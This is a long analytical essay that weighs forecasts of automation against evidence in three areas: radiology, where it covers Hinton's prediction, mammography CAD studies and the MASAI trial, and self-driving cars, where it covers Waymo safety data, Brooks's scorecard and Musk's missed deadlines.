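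It is less clear that cheaper reading causes this growth. Suppose a scan costs $200, of which $50 pays for the reading. If the hospital passes on the whole 30% saving on the reading, the price of the scan falls by $15, or 7.5%. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, the best-known study of how patients respond to the price of care, a 10% lower price led to only about 2% more use. At that rate, the number of scans would rise by about 1.5%, far short of 13%.

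Speed may affect demand for scans more than price does. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors began to use scans when the results would once have come too late. The ageing population would also need more scans even without AI. Growth in demand protects radiologists' jobs, but Hinton probably attributes too much of that growth to AI.

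The number of people trained to operate the scanners also limits this growth. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) estimate in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than a region of its size should have.

### Early or wrong?

Hinton now says he was "way early". He still expects AI to do nearly all the reading eventually, with radiologists consulted in "a few very tricky cases", but he no longer claims to know whether there will be fewer radiologists. Some hospital managers think the change could already have happened. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. On this view, regulation is the main obstacle.

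The 2016 forecast can reasonably be called early for image reading, because the software has gone from single findings to most of the abdomen in nine years, and the remaining scans don't look fundamentally different. But any failed forecast can be called early if it has no new deadline. Hinton's 2023 version has a deadline of 2038 at the latest. A suitable test would give the software every scan, including blurred and unusual ones, that arrives at several hospitals whose scans were not used to train it. Months later, when biopsies and follow-up visits had settled the diagnoses, researchers could compare its reports with those of the radiologists on duty.

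Testing Katz's view requires different evidence, which may come first from Europe, where software can already sign some reports. If most hospitals that are free to use it this way don't, the rules were not the main obstacle. If they do, the number of radiologists they employ per thousand scans will matter, and above all the number they still hire to read scans remotely at night. Hinton was wrong about more than the date if that job, which is close to the one he had in mind, survives software that can legally do the same work.

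## Reading screening mammograms: a failed first generation and the trials of the second

When Hinton made his forecast in 2016, American radiologists had been using software for almost twenty years to help them read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women who have no symptoms. By 2012, radiologists in a large network of US clinics were using the software on 83% of screening mammograms. Two big studies of those clinics found that it didn't help. A newer kind of software has since done well in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women.

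### Two readers and a two-year wait

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently (double reading). If they disagree, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the United States, only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

Researchers judge a programme first by how many cancers it finds per 1,000 women, typically about five or six. A radiologist could raise that number by recalling almost everybody, so they also count recalls, most of which turn out to be false alarms. Neither count includes the cancers that radiologists missed. To find those, researchers wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Some of these tumours were visible on the mammogram, and others grew later. The two kinds of cancer together give the sensitivity of screening:

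sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly do not recall.

### Approved in 1998, paid for from 2002

The first generation of software was called computer-aided detection, or CAD. The US regulator approved the first product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. The radiologist read the mammogram as usual, then switched on a monitor that marked suspicious areas and looked at those areas again.

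The FDA (1998) announced that ImageChecker raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed, so the device would have to catch nearly eight of those ten to achieve that gain. The evidence came from the manufacturer's studies. The agency's advisory panel endorsed the device unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. An FDA medical officer told the panel that the device could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review, an estimate that could also have served as a warning about false alarms.

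In 2001 radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20, at a total cost of over $400 million a year. These payments gave clinics a reason to buy the software whether or not it found more cancers.

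### What happened in the clinics

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 222,135 women who had mammograms at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during that time. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 323,973 women at 66 clinics between 2003 and 2009, after digital images had begun to replace film. They compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD to about 130,000 read without it.

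| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

(The Fenton columns cover the seven clinics that adopted CAD.)

At Fenton's seven clinics, biopsies also rose by 20%. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms there after the change, so sensitivity could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%. The study showed harm from false alarms but did not rule out the benefit the FDA had announced. Lehman's study was large enough to show that this benefit was very unlikely. Neither study was randomised, so clinics that used CAD may have differed in other ways, though both studies adjusted for the women's age and breast density.

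CAD did better in one randomised trial. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists without it in 31,057 women at three English centres. The two methods found virtually the same number of cancers. CAD may have been an adequate replacement for a second radiologist but useless in American clinics, which had added it to readings by a single radiologist.

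Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, forecast that CAD would become "an increasingly important tool". They were right about adoption, which kept growing for years, but the software then on sale did not help radiologists find cancer early.

### From the laboratory to 1,000 ordinary women

Most of the early evidence came from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a fixed set of old mammograms, or from tests of whether the software marked known cancers. Cancers make up a far larger share of these sets than of the mammograms a clinic sees. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the cases were women whose cancers had appeared after radiologists passed a mammogram as clear.

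With CAD, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. Across all their readings, they identified 58 more cancers and raised 118 more false alarms. Most doctors would accept about two more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

At an ordinary screening, only about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. If CAD had the same effect there, it would find half an extra cancer per 1,000 women and cause about 70 extra false alarms, or about 140 for each extra cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated 156 from the clinics, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). The close match is partly luck, because the laboratory cases were unusually hard. But it suggests that a reader study can measure the software's effect on radiologists fairly well and still mislead readers about its value,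 because the study includes too many cancers.

Radiologists in clinics also had to consider about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer that CAD marked. In the laboratory test, it had marked 73 of the 89 healthy women's cases. Radiologists who took the marks seriously recalled more women, as probably happened at Fenton's seven clinics. If radiologists learned to dismiss nearly all the marks, the software made no difference, and recalls in Lehman's study were about the same with and without it.

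A radiologist may also be reassured by the absence of a mark. An earlier reader study found that radiologists were less likely to act on some visible tumours if CAD had left them unmarked. This could explain why the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who read mammograms both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83% with it and 90% without it. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result because it came from only part of their data.

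### Neural networks on old mammograms

In January 2020 McKinney and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, published a retrospective study in *Nature* comparing neural networks with radiologists. They trained the networks on past mammograms and tested them on mammograms from about 26,000 British and 3,000 American women whose later diagnoses were known. The system missed a smaller share of cancers than the radiologists had in their original decisions, by 9.4 percentage points in the American data and 2.7 in the British. Its false alarm rate was also lower, by 5.7 and 1.2 points respectively. In a simulation of double reading, it reduced the second reader's work by 88%.

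No woman's care depended on these results, and CAD had also looked good before clinics began using it. *ESR Essentials* (2025), guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies. In reader studies, AI was clearly more accurate than radiologists, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81 on standard mammograms. But it only matched the decisions that radiologists had made during real screening. Radiologists probably do worse in a reader study than at work, where they usually have a woman's earlier mammograms and know that their decision will affect her care.

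*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a later, larger test of Google's system, on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services in England. The system found 54% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, with slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. They had to reset the score at which it flagged a case because the new mammograms differed from the old ones. A service that installed it with the old setting would have got different results from those in the study.

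### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on the new software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that, between April 2021 and December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score.

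| Score | Who read the mammogram | Help from the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two radiologists | The score and marks, with a warning on the riskiest 1% of all mammograms |

Radiologists were supposed to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They saw the score from the start but had to finish their own reading before turning on the marks. They rolled a die before each session so that they couldn't choose which group to work on.

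Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the two-year follow-up. The main results were:

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
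| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Subtracting cancers from recalls leaves 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without, so finding 76 more cancers added only seven false alarms. Fenton and colleagues had estimated that CAD added 156 false alarms for each extra cancer found. The 44% is a reduction in readings rather than hours, though, and radiologists may well spend longer on a mammogram with a score of 10.

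The trial aimed to show that AI did not increase interval cancers, the main outcome, by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its aim. But the interval also includes 1, so the apparent 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". Fewer women in the trial did have interval cancers with AI (82, against 93 without it), but this does not establish that the software reduced them.

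Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 may be tumours that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. These extra cancers raise the sensitivity figure whether or not finding them helped the patients.

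The types of extra cancer found are mildly reassuring, because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer. If the software mainly found tumours sooner, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening. MASAI has not shown whether fewer women die, and it tested one program on one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden.

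### Germany, Denmark and England

Larger programmes have reported similar gains without randomisation. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025), radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same number of women. After Denmark's national programme adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and reading work fell by a third. Other things can change when a programme adopts AI, so these results mainly show that MASAI's gains were not limited to southern Sweden.

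In November 2026 the NHS launched EDITH, a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It was recruiting in early December.

Other researchers have used AI to identify women at high risk among those whose mammograms looked clear, a job that radiologists don't normally do. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women selected this way. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. AI had selected both groups, so the trial shows that MRI helps such women but doesn't compare AI with other ways of choosing them.

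### One radiologist instead of two

In programmes that follow MASAI's rule, the software replaces most of the second radiologist's readings. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, and radiologists still decide whom to recall. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) suggests how many cancers would be missed if the remaining radiologist no longer read the lowest-risk mammograms. Scores of 1 to 7 covered 73% of the mammograms from women without cancer, but also 26 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A programme that let the software clear those mammograms alone would save most of the remaining work and miss nearly 3% of the cancers it now finds. That loss is far smaller than MASAI's 29% gain, so a programme that adopted both changes might still find more cancers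 overall, though someone would have to take responsibility for those the software missed.

The FDA's 1998 figure implied that software would raise sensitivity by almost eight percentage points. In MASAI, which began 23 years later and used different software, the gain was 6.7 points. The trial also supports part of Obermeyer and Emanuel's 2016 forecast that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work within "years, not decades". It began within five years of the forecast, and 44% of the work of reading mammograms in a double-reading programme is a fair interpretation of "much".

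The saving depends on having a second reader to replace. Most American clinics have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they could not cut readings this way without leaving some mammograms to the software alone. If they add the new software to that one reading, as they did with CAD, they will be using it in a way MASAI did not test.

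## Driving: judged out of reach in 2004, promised for 2020, running in some cities in 2026

The best-known early forecast about driving expected too little of computers, whereas most forecasts about medicine expected automation too soon. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that computers could not take over. In a passage that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne quote in *The Future of Employment*, they wrote that the driver has so much to take into account that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the turn. In 2007, robot cars were turning left across traffic driven by people.

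### Why a left turn looked impossible to program

*How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) set two conditions for a computer to replace a person. Somebody has to put the information into a form the computer can use, and express the processing as rules. The rules can be deductive, as when an airport kiosk checks whether a credit card matches a booking, or inductive, as when a statistical model estimates them from past cases. The paper's example of inductive rules was mortgage software that predicted defaults from fourteen items on the application form.

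Levy and Murnane thought the left turn met neither condition. A truck driver uses what he sees and hears from the street and the sidewalk, and what he feels through the brake pedal and the steering wheel. They doubted that anyone could state the rules for using all this information, even if engineers could record it. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line "We can know more than we can tell" and gave the example of a parent who can ride a bicycle but can't explain it well enough to stop a child from falling off.

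This was a fair description of most software in 2004. But Levy and Murnane had listed neural networks among the ways of finding inductive rules, so their theory already allowed for a computer that learned to drive from examples. They didn't expect such methods to cope with anything as varied as a street. They also wrote that tasks like this one could not be put into rules "at least today". Their claim had no date attached, so it has no timing error, though it was plainly too pessimistic. Susskind, another economist, points out that Levy and Murnane had made the same judgement about driving in a 2003 paper with David Autor, and that economists who analyse work task by task have often underestimated machines.

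Engineers also avoided part of the problem, because a robot car doesn't have to copy a human driver. It can use lasers and radar to measure the distance and speed of each oncoming vehicle, then calculate whether it has time to turn. Suppose the turn takes 4 seconds and the programmers want a margin of 3, so the robot needs 7 seconds. If the nearest oncoming car is 90 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour), it will arrive in 6 seconds, and the robot waits. If the car is 120 metres away, the robot has 8 seconds and goes. The difficult part is making sure that the sensors haven't missed a cyclist behind a van, and predicting what everybody else is about to do.

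### Three races and a fleet of Priuses

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle finished. The one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about seven miles, which seemed to support Levy and Murnane's view.

DARPA ran the race again in October 2005, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Its lasers detected flat ground a short distance ahead, and its software used the camera image of that ground to identify similar ground farther away, so nobody had to program in a description of a desert road.

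The third race, in November 2007, took place in a mock town on a former air force base in California. The vehicles had to obey traffic laws while driving among human-driven cars and other robots. They had to turn left across oncoming traffic to qualify. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. In October 2010 Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. They had covered about 140,000 miles on public roads, always with somebody in the driver's seat.

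The demonstration that Levy and Murnane found hard to imagine came within three to six years. Their example was a truck driver, though, and trucking companies still employ people to drive in 2026. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027. Levy and Murnane also wrote that software mostly solves the problems its programmers foresaw and that people still have to solve new ones. That claim has held up better, since robot taxis still need staff to help them when they get stranded.

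### Cars promised for 2020

By 2012 expectations had become very optimistic. *Autonomous car forecasts*, from the website Driverless Future, collected promises by executives and officials and gave a source for each. The selection below compares some of these promises with what had happened by their deadlines.

| Who, and when | Forecast | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Google's driverless car on the market by 2018 | A taxi service near Phoenix, with staff in the driver's seat |
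| Andy Palmer, Nissan, 2013 | Cars that drive themselves in city traffic, on sale by 2020 | None |
| Stefan Moser, Audi, 2014 | The next A8 drives itself "with full autonomy" in 2017 | On sale, but the driver had to drive it |
| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary, 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world by 2025 | Driverless taxis in some American and Chinese cities and in Abu Dhabi |
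| Andrew Ng, Baidu, 2016 | A large number of self-driving cars on the road by 2019 | Test fleets, nearly all with safety drivers |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel for taxi fleets by 2021 | None, and Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| Harald Krüger, BMW, 2016 | A self-driving electric car, the iNext, in 2021 | On sale under another name, but the driver had to drive it |
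| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA, 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on the road within four years | Driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix |

Fields said that if anyone had predicted such an announcement ten years earlier, people would have called them "crazy or nuts or both", according to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, has shown audiences a slide of such forecasts for years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the annual review of his own predictions, Brooks (2026) wrote that 18 of the 20 forecasts on the slide had reached their target dates and that none had come true, even late. In an earlier review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) counted 21 forecasts and explained that they came from a web page as it stood in March 2017. The page was probably Driverless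 Future's, since its forecasts from before that date closely match his description.

### Did none of them come true?

Brooks is right about the largest group, the carmakers who said they would sell customers cars that did all the driving. At the start of 2026 no carmaker was selling one. The closest was a system that Mercedes began selling in Germany in 2022, which let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic as long as they took over when alerted.

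Some forecasts were more modest. Toyota said only that it would sell its first models "capable of autonomous highway driving" by 2020. In April 2021 it began selling cars in Japan that could steer and change lanes on highways while the driver watched with hands off the wheel. If that counts as autonomous driving, Toyota was a few months late. By a stricter definition, the forecast hasn't come true, because the driver still has to pay attention.

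Other forecasts didn't require that people be able to buy the cars. Richard Holman, who studied future trends for General Motors, said in 2016 that most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner. In October 2020 Waymo, formerly Google's car project, opened a taxi service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. Taken literally, the forecast came true with less than three months to spare. Huang's also came true, although he made it too late to be on the slide. Brooks's count of "none" depends on excluding Waymo's service, which he does because staff elsewhere could help the cars. If the service were included, a fair count would be one or two successes out of 18.

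One or two is still a terrible score, partly because of how the forecasts were worded. Milakis (2014), in *Envisioning Automated Vehicles within the Built Environment*, listed six carmakers, including Nissan, Audi and BMW, that expected by 2020 to sell vehicles able to drive themselves "at least part of the time". Cars that could steer themselves along a highway under the driver's supervision were common by then, so this much weaker forecast was about right for the industry. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* had to explain separately what each company meant by an autonomous vehicle, and people who read only the headlines would have missed these differences.

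Quartz also quotes what may have been the best forecast of the period. In 2016 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's car project, told an audience that people were hearing driverless cars would take three years or thirty, and that the answer was "a bit of both". Four and a half years later the public could ride without a driver in one suburb, and ten years later most Americans still can't do so where they live. According to Brooks, Urmson had earlier hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence, and he later said they would spread slowly over 30 to 50 years.

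### 275 million miles without a death

Ten years passed between Google's announcement and the first driverless rides for the public, although Google had already sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in one of its cars in October 2015. One successful trip is enough for a demonstration, but a company that removes the driver permanently needs to know how often trips go badly, and the worst outcomes are very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars matched the safety of American drivers, who were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

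Suppose the cars have driven n miles and killed nobody. If the true death rate is p per mile, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the testers need enough miles that a car with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of getting this far without a death. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

With p at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure and the example of a fleet of 100 cars, which would need about twelve and a half years to drive that distance at 25 miles an hour, day and night. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Human drivers would have caused about 0.0015 deaths over the 140,000 miles that Google had driven by 2010, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of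 how Google's cars compared.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them. Some safety engineers think their calculation overstates the problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a specialist mailing list, one researcher objects that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage. The useful question is how much test driving adds to the evidence from design reviews, simulation and test tracks.

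An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose this earlier evidence leaves the engineers 90% sure that their car is a good one, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and they see a 10% chance that it is a bad one, with 3 deaths over the same distance. A bad car would have a 78% chance of killing somebody within 50 million miles. If the car drives that far without a death, the probability that it is bad falls from 10% to under 3%, after less than a fifth of the mileage in the formula. But this result depends heavily on the initial 90% estimate, which comes from the company seeking the permit.

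California issued permits in steps, without waiting for companies to drive 275 million miles. It first allowed tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, then paid rides in certain areas. Waymo therefore collected most of its safety evidence while carrying passengers. This compromise is sensible but takes years, and the executives who promised self-driving cars for 2020 seem to have allowed almost no time for it.

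### What Waymo's mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the reduction was even larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, but advises some caution about the method.

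Those two numbers imply that Waymo expected human drivers to have about 1,026 injury crashes, and that its own cars had about 185. With counts this large, chance would move the reduction by only about three percentage points either way. The human figure is less reliable because people often don't report minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report nearly everything. Analysts must therefore estimate how many human crashes are missing from the records, and they must also compare the two groups on similar kinds of road.

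An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the general result. It looked at roughly 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical of the comparison because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Even so, errors in the data would have to be very large to remove a gap of two-thirds, so Waymo drives more safely than the average person on the streets where it operates.

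Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to show whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's formula, and Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash counts in the comparison because the national death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, too few to measure a difference reliably.

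The national rate is also a poor standard for Waymo because it includes drunk drivers on country roads at night. Many versions of Waymo's software drove the 271 million miles, mostly on city streets in places with little snow, so those miles are only indirect evidence about the next version or about winter driving in Boston.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

In November 2026 Waymo was operating in 13 areas of the United States by its own count (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), though *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives the number as 15. It was giving more than half a million rides a week. This is still far from wide adoption, since Uber arranges more than 30 million trips a day worldwide.

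The best public data come from California, where Waymo has to report to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the third quarter, however, rides fell by 3% while the cars drove 18% more miles. The cars were empty for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent them to prepare for new areas. Human drivers for Uber and Lyft also drove nearly 40% of their miles without passengers in 2018, according to a state study. But Waymo had been reducing its share of empty miles, and it has lost about half of that improvement.

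Freeways have caused the most trouble. Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in the spring and summer of 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". They had repeatedly driven into construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), and one had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic (Campbell 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo says nobody was hurt. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including those outside California. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

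The cars can fail in these ways and still have 82% fewer injury crashes. Any human driver understands why a police car is weaving slowly across all the lanes, even the first time it happens. The situation is so rare that a self-driving car's failure to understand it barely affects the average crash rate, but a regulator who watched the video would still be right to act.

The other operators are further behind or have shut down. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the downtown of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a woman whom another vehicle had just knocked into its path, then dragged her along the street. Cruise was not open about what had happened, and California suspended its permits. General Motors closed the taxi business in December 2024. Zoox, owned by Amazon, carries passengers in parts of Las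 Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel.

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to watch the car. Brooks reports that the fleet began with about 30 cars and had at least seven accidents by October. That month Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said there would be 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which would bring it to about 60 cars. Tesla began giving a few rides without the employee in January 2026.

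China is the only other country with driverless taxis on a large scale. The search company Baidu said its service had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also carry paying passengers without a driver.

### Does a car with remote helpers count as driverless?

All the American services have staff who can help a car remotely. When a Waymo car's software has low confidence in what to do, it sends a request to a person, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or marks a place for the car to go. Brooks once watched a Waymo try three times to pass a delivery truck on the steep hill outside his house while he stood in the road blocking it. After a pause, the car turned round and left, and he inferred that somebody had instructed it to.

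Brooks argues that cars like this are not driverless. He says that when he made his forecasts in 2018, a self-driving car meant one that needed no control inputs from anyone once it had been told where to go. Remote staff also cost money, and the point of a robot taxi was to save the driver's wages. In 2020 Waymo refused to say whether each of its overseers looked after more than one car. If each looked after only one, Waymo still needed one worker per car, in an office instead of the driver's seat.

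That objection was strong in 2020 but is much weaker now that California publishes how often Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance. They made 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. Brooks wrote in January that cars were believed to need help every few miles, which was about right for Cruise in 2023. The California figure may leave out requests that staff answer before the car has to stop, but these are unlikely to account for so large a difference.

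Remote help takes little work. Waymo's California cars stopped for help about 1,760 times a day. If each stop took a remote worker three minutes, which is a guess, the total would be about 88 hours of work a day. The cars drove about 362,000 miles a day, which would take human drivers about 24,000 hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. Even if the guess is ten times too low, most of the driver's labour has gone. But Waymo also needs workers that a taxi company doesn't, including gig workers who earn about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

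The best argument for Brooks's view is what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. Human taxi drivers would have carried on, because each uses their own judgement. Waymo later said it would change the software so that cars needed confirmation less often.

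In a forecast about safety, whether a taxi counts as driverless should depend on who brakes when a child runs into the road. At Waymo it is always the car, because a remote adviser would find out too late, so Waymo's service is unsupervised and counts as driverless. Tesla's first taxis were supervised, because an employee sat in the passenger seat to stop the car in an emergency. Brooks's objection is better as a prediction of what would go wrong than as a definition. Waymo's service in San Francisco depended on a small group of people being available at the right moment, and a larger disaster, such as an earthquake that also brought down the phone network, would strain that arrangement much more.

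### Three people who kept giving dates

Most executives made one or two forecasts about driverless cars and then stopped talking about them. Musk has made dozens. This is a sample:

| Said in | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Teslas drive 90% of miles themselves | 2016 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | December 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | December 2017 | Missed |
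| May 2017 | The driver can sleep at the wheel | 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Over a million robot taxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | Teslas drive more reliably than a person | December 2021 | Missed |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | December 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened on time, but supervised |
| July 2025 | Robot taxis for about half the US population | December 2025 | Missed |
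| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | December 2026 | Due at the end of this month |

In October 2014 Musk had been more careful, allowing five or six years for the technology and another two or three for regulators. Within a year he had brought the date forward by two years. Since then the deadline has usually been between six months and two years away. A forecaster who is learning should predict a shorter wait as the years pass, with an occasional setback. Musk's predicted wait hardly shrank for a decade, so each new date was very little help in judging when the cars would arrive. He missed every deadline for full autonomy that fell by the end of 2025. In 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that investors had brought against Tesla over some of these statements, ruling that they were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Dates like "next year for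 sure" are not especially vague, but the ruling suggests that a sensible investor should have given them little weight.

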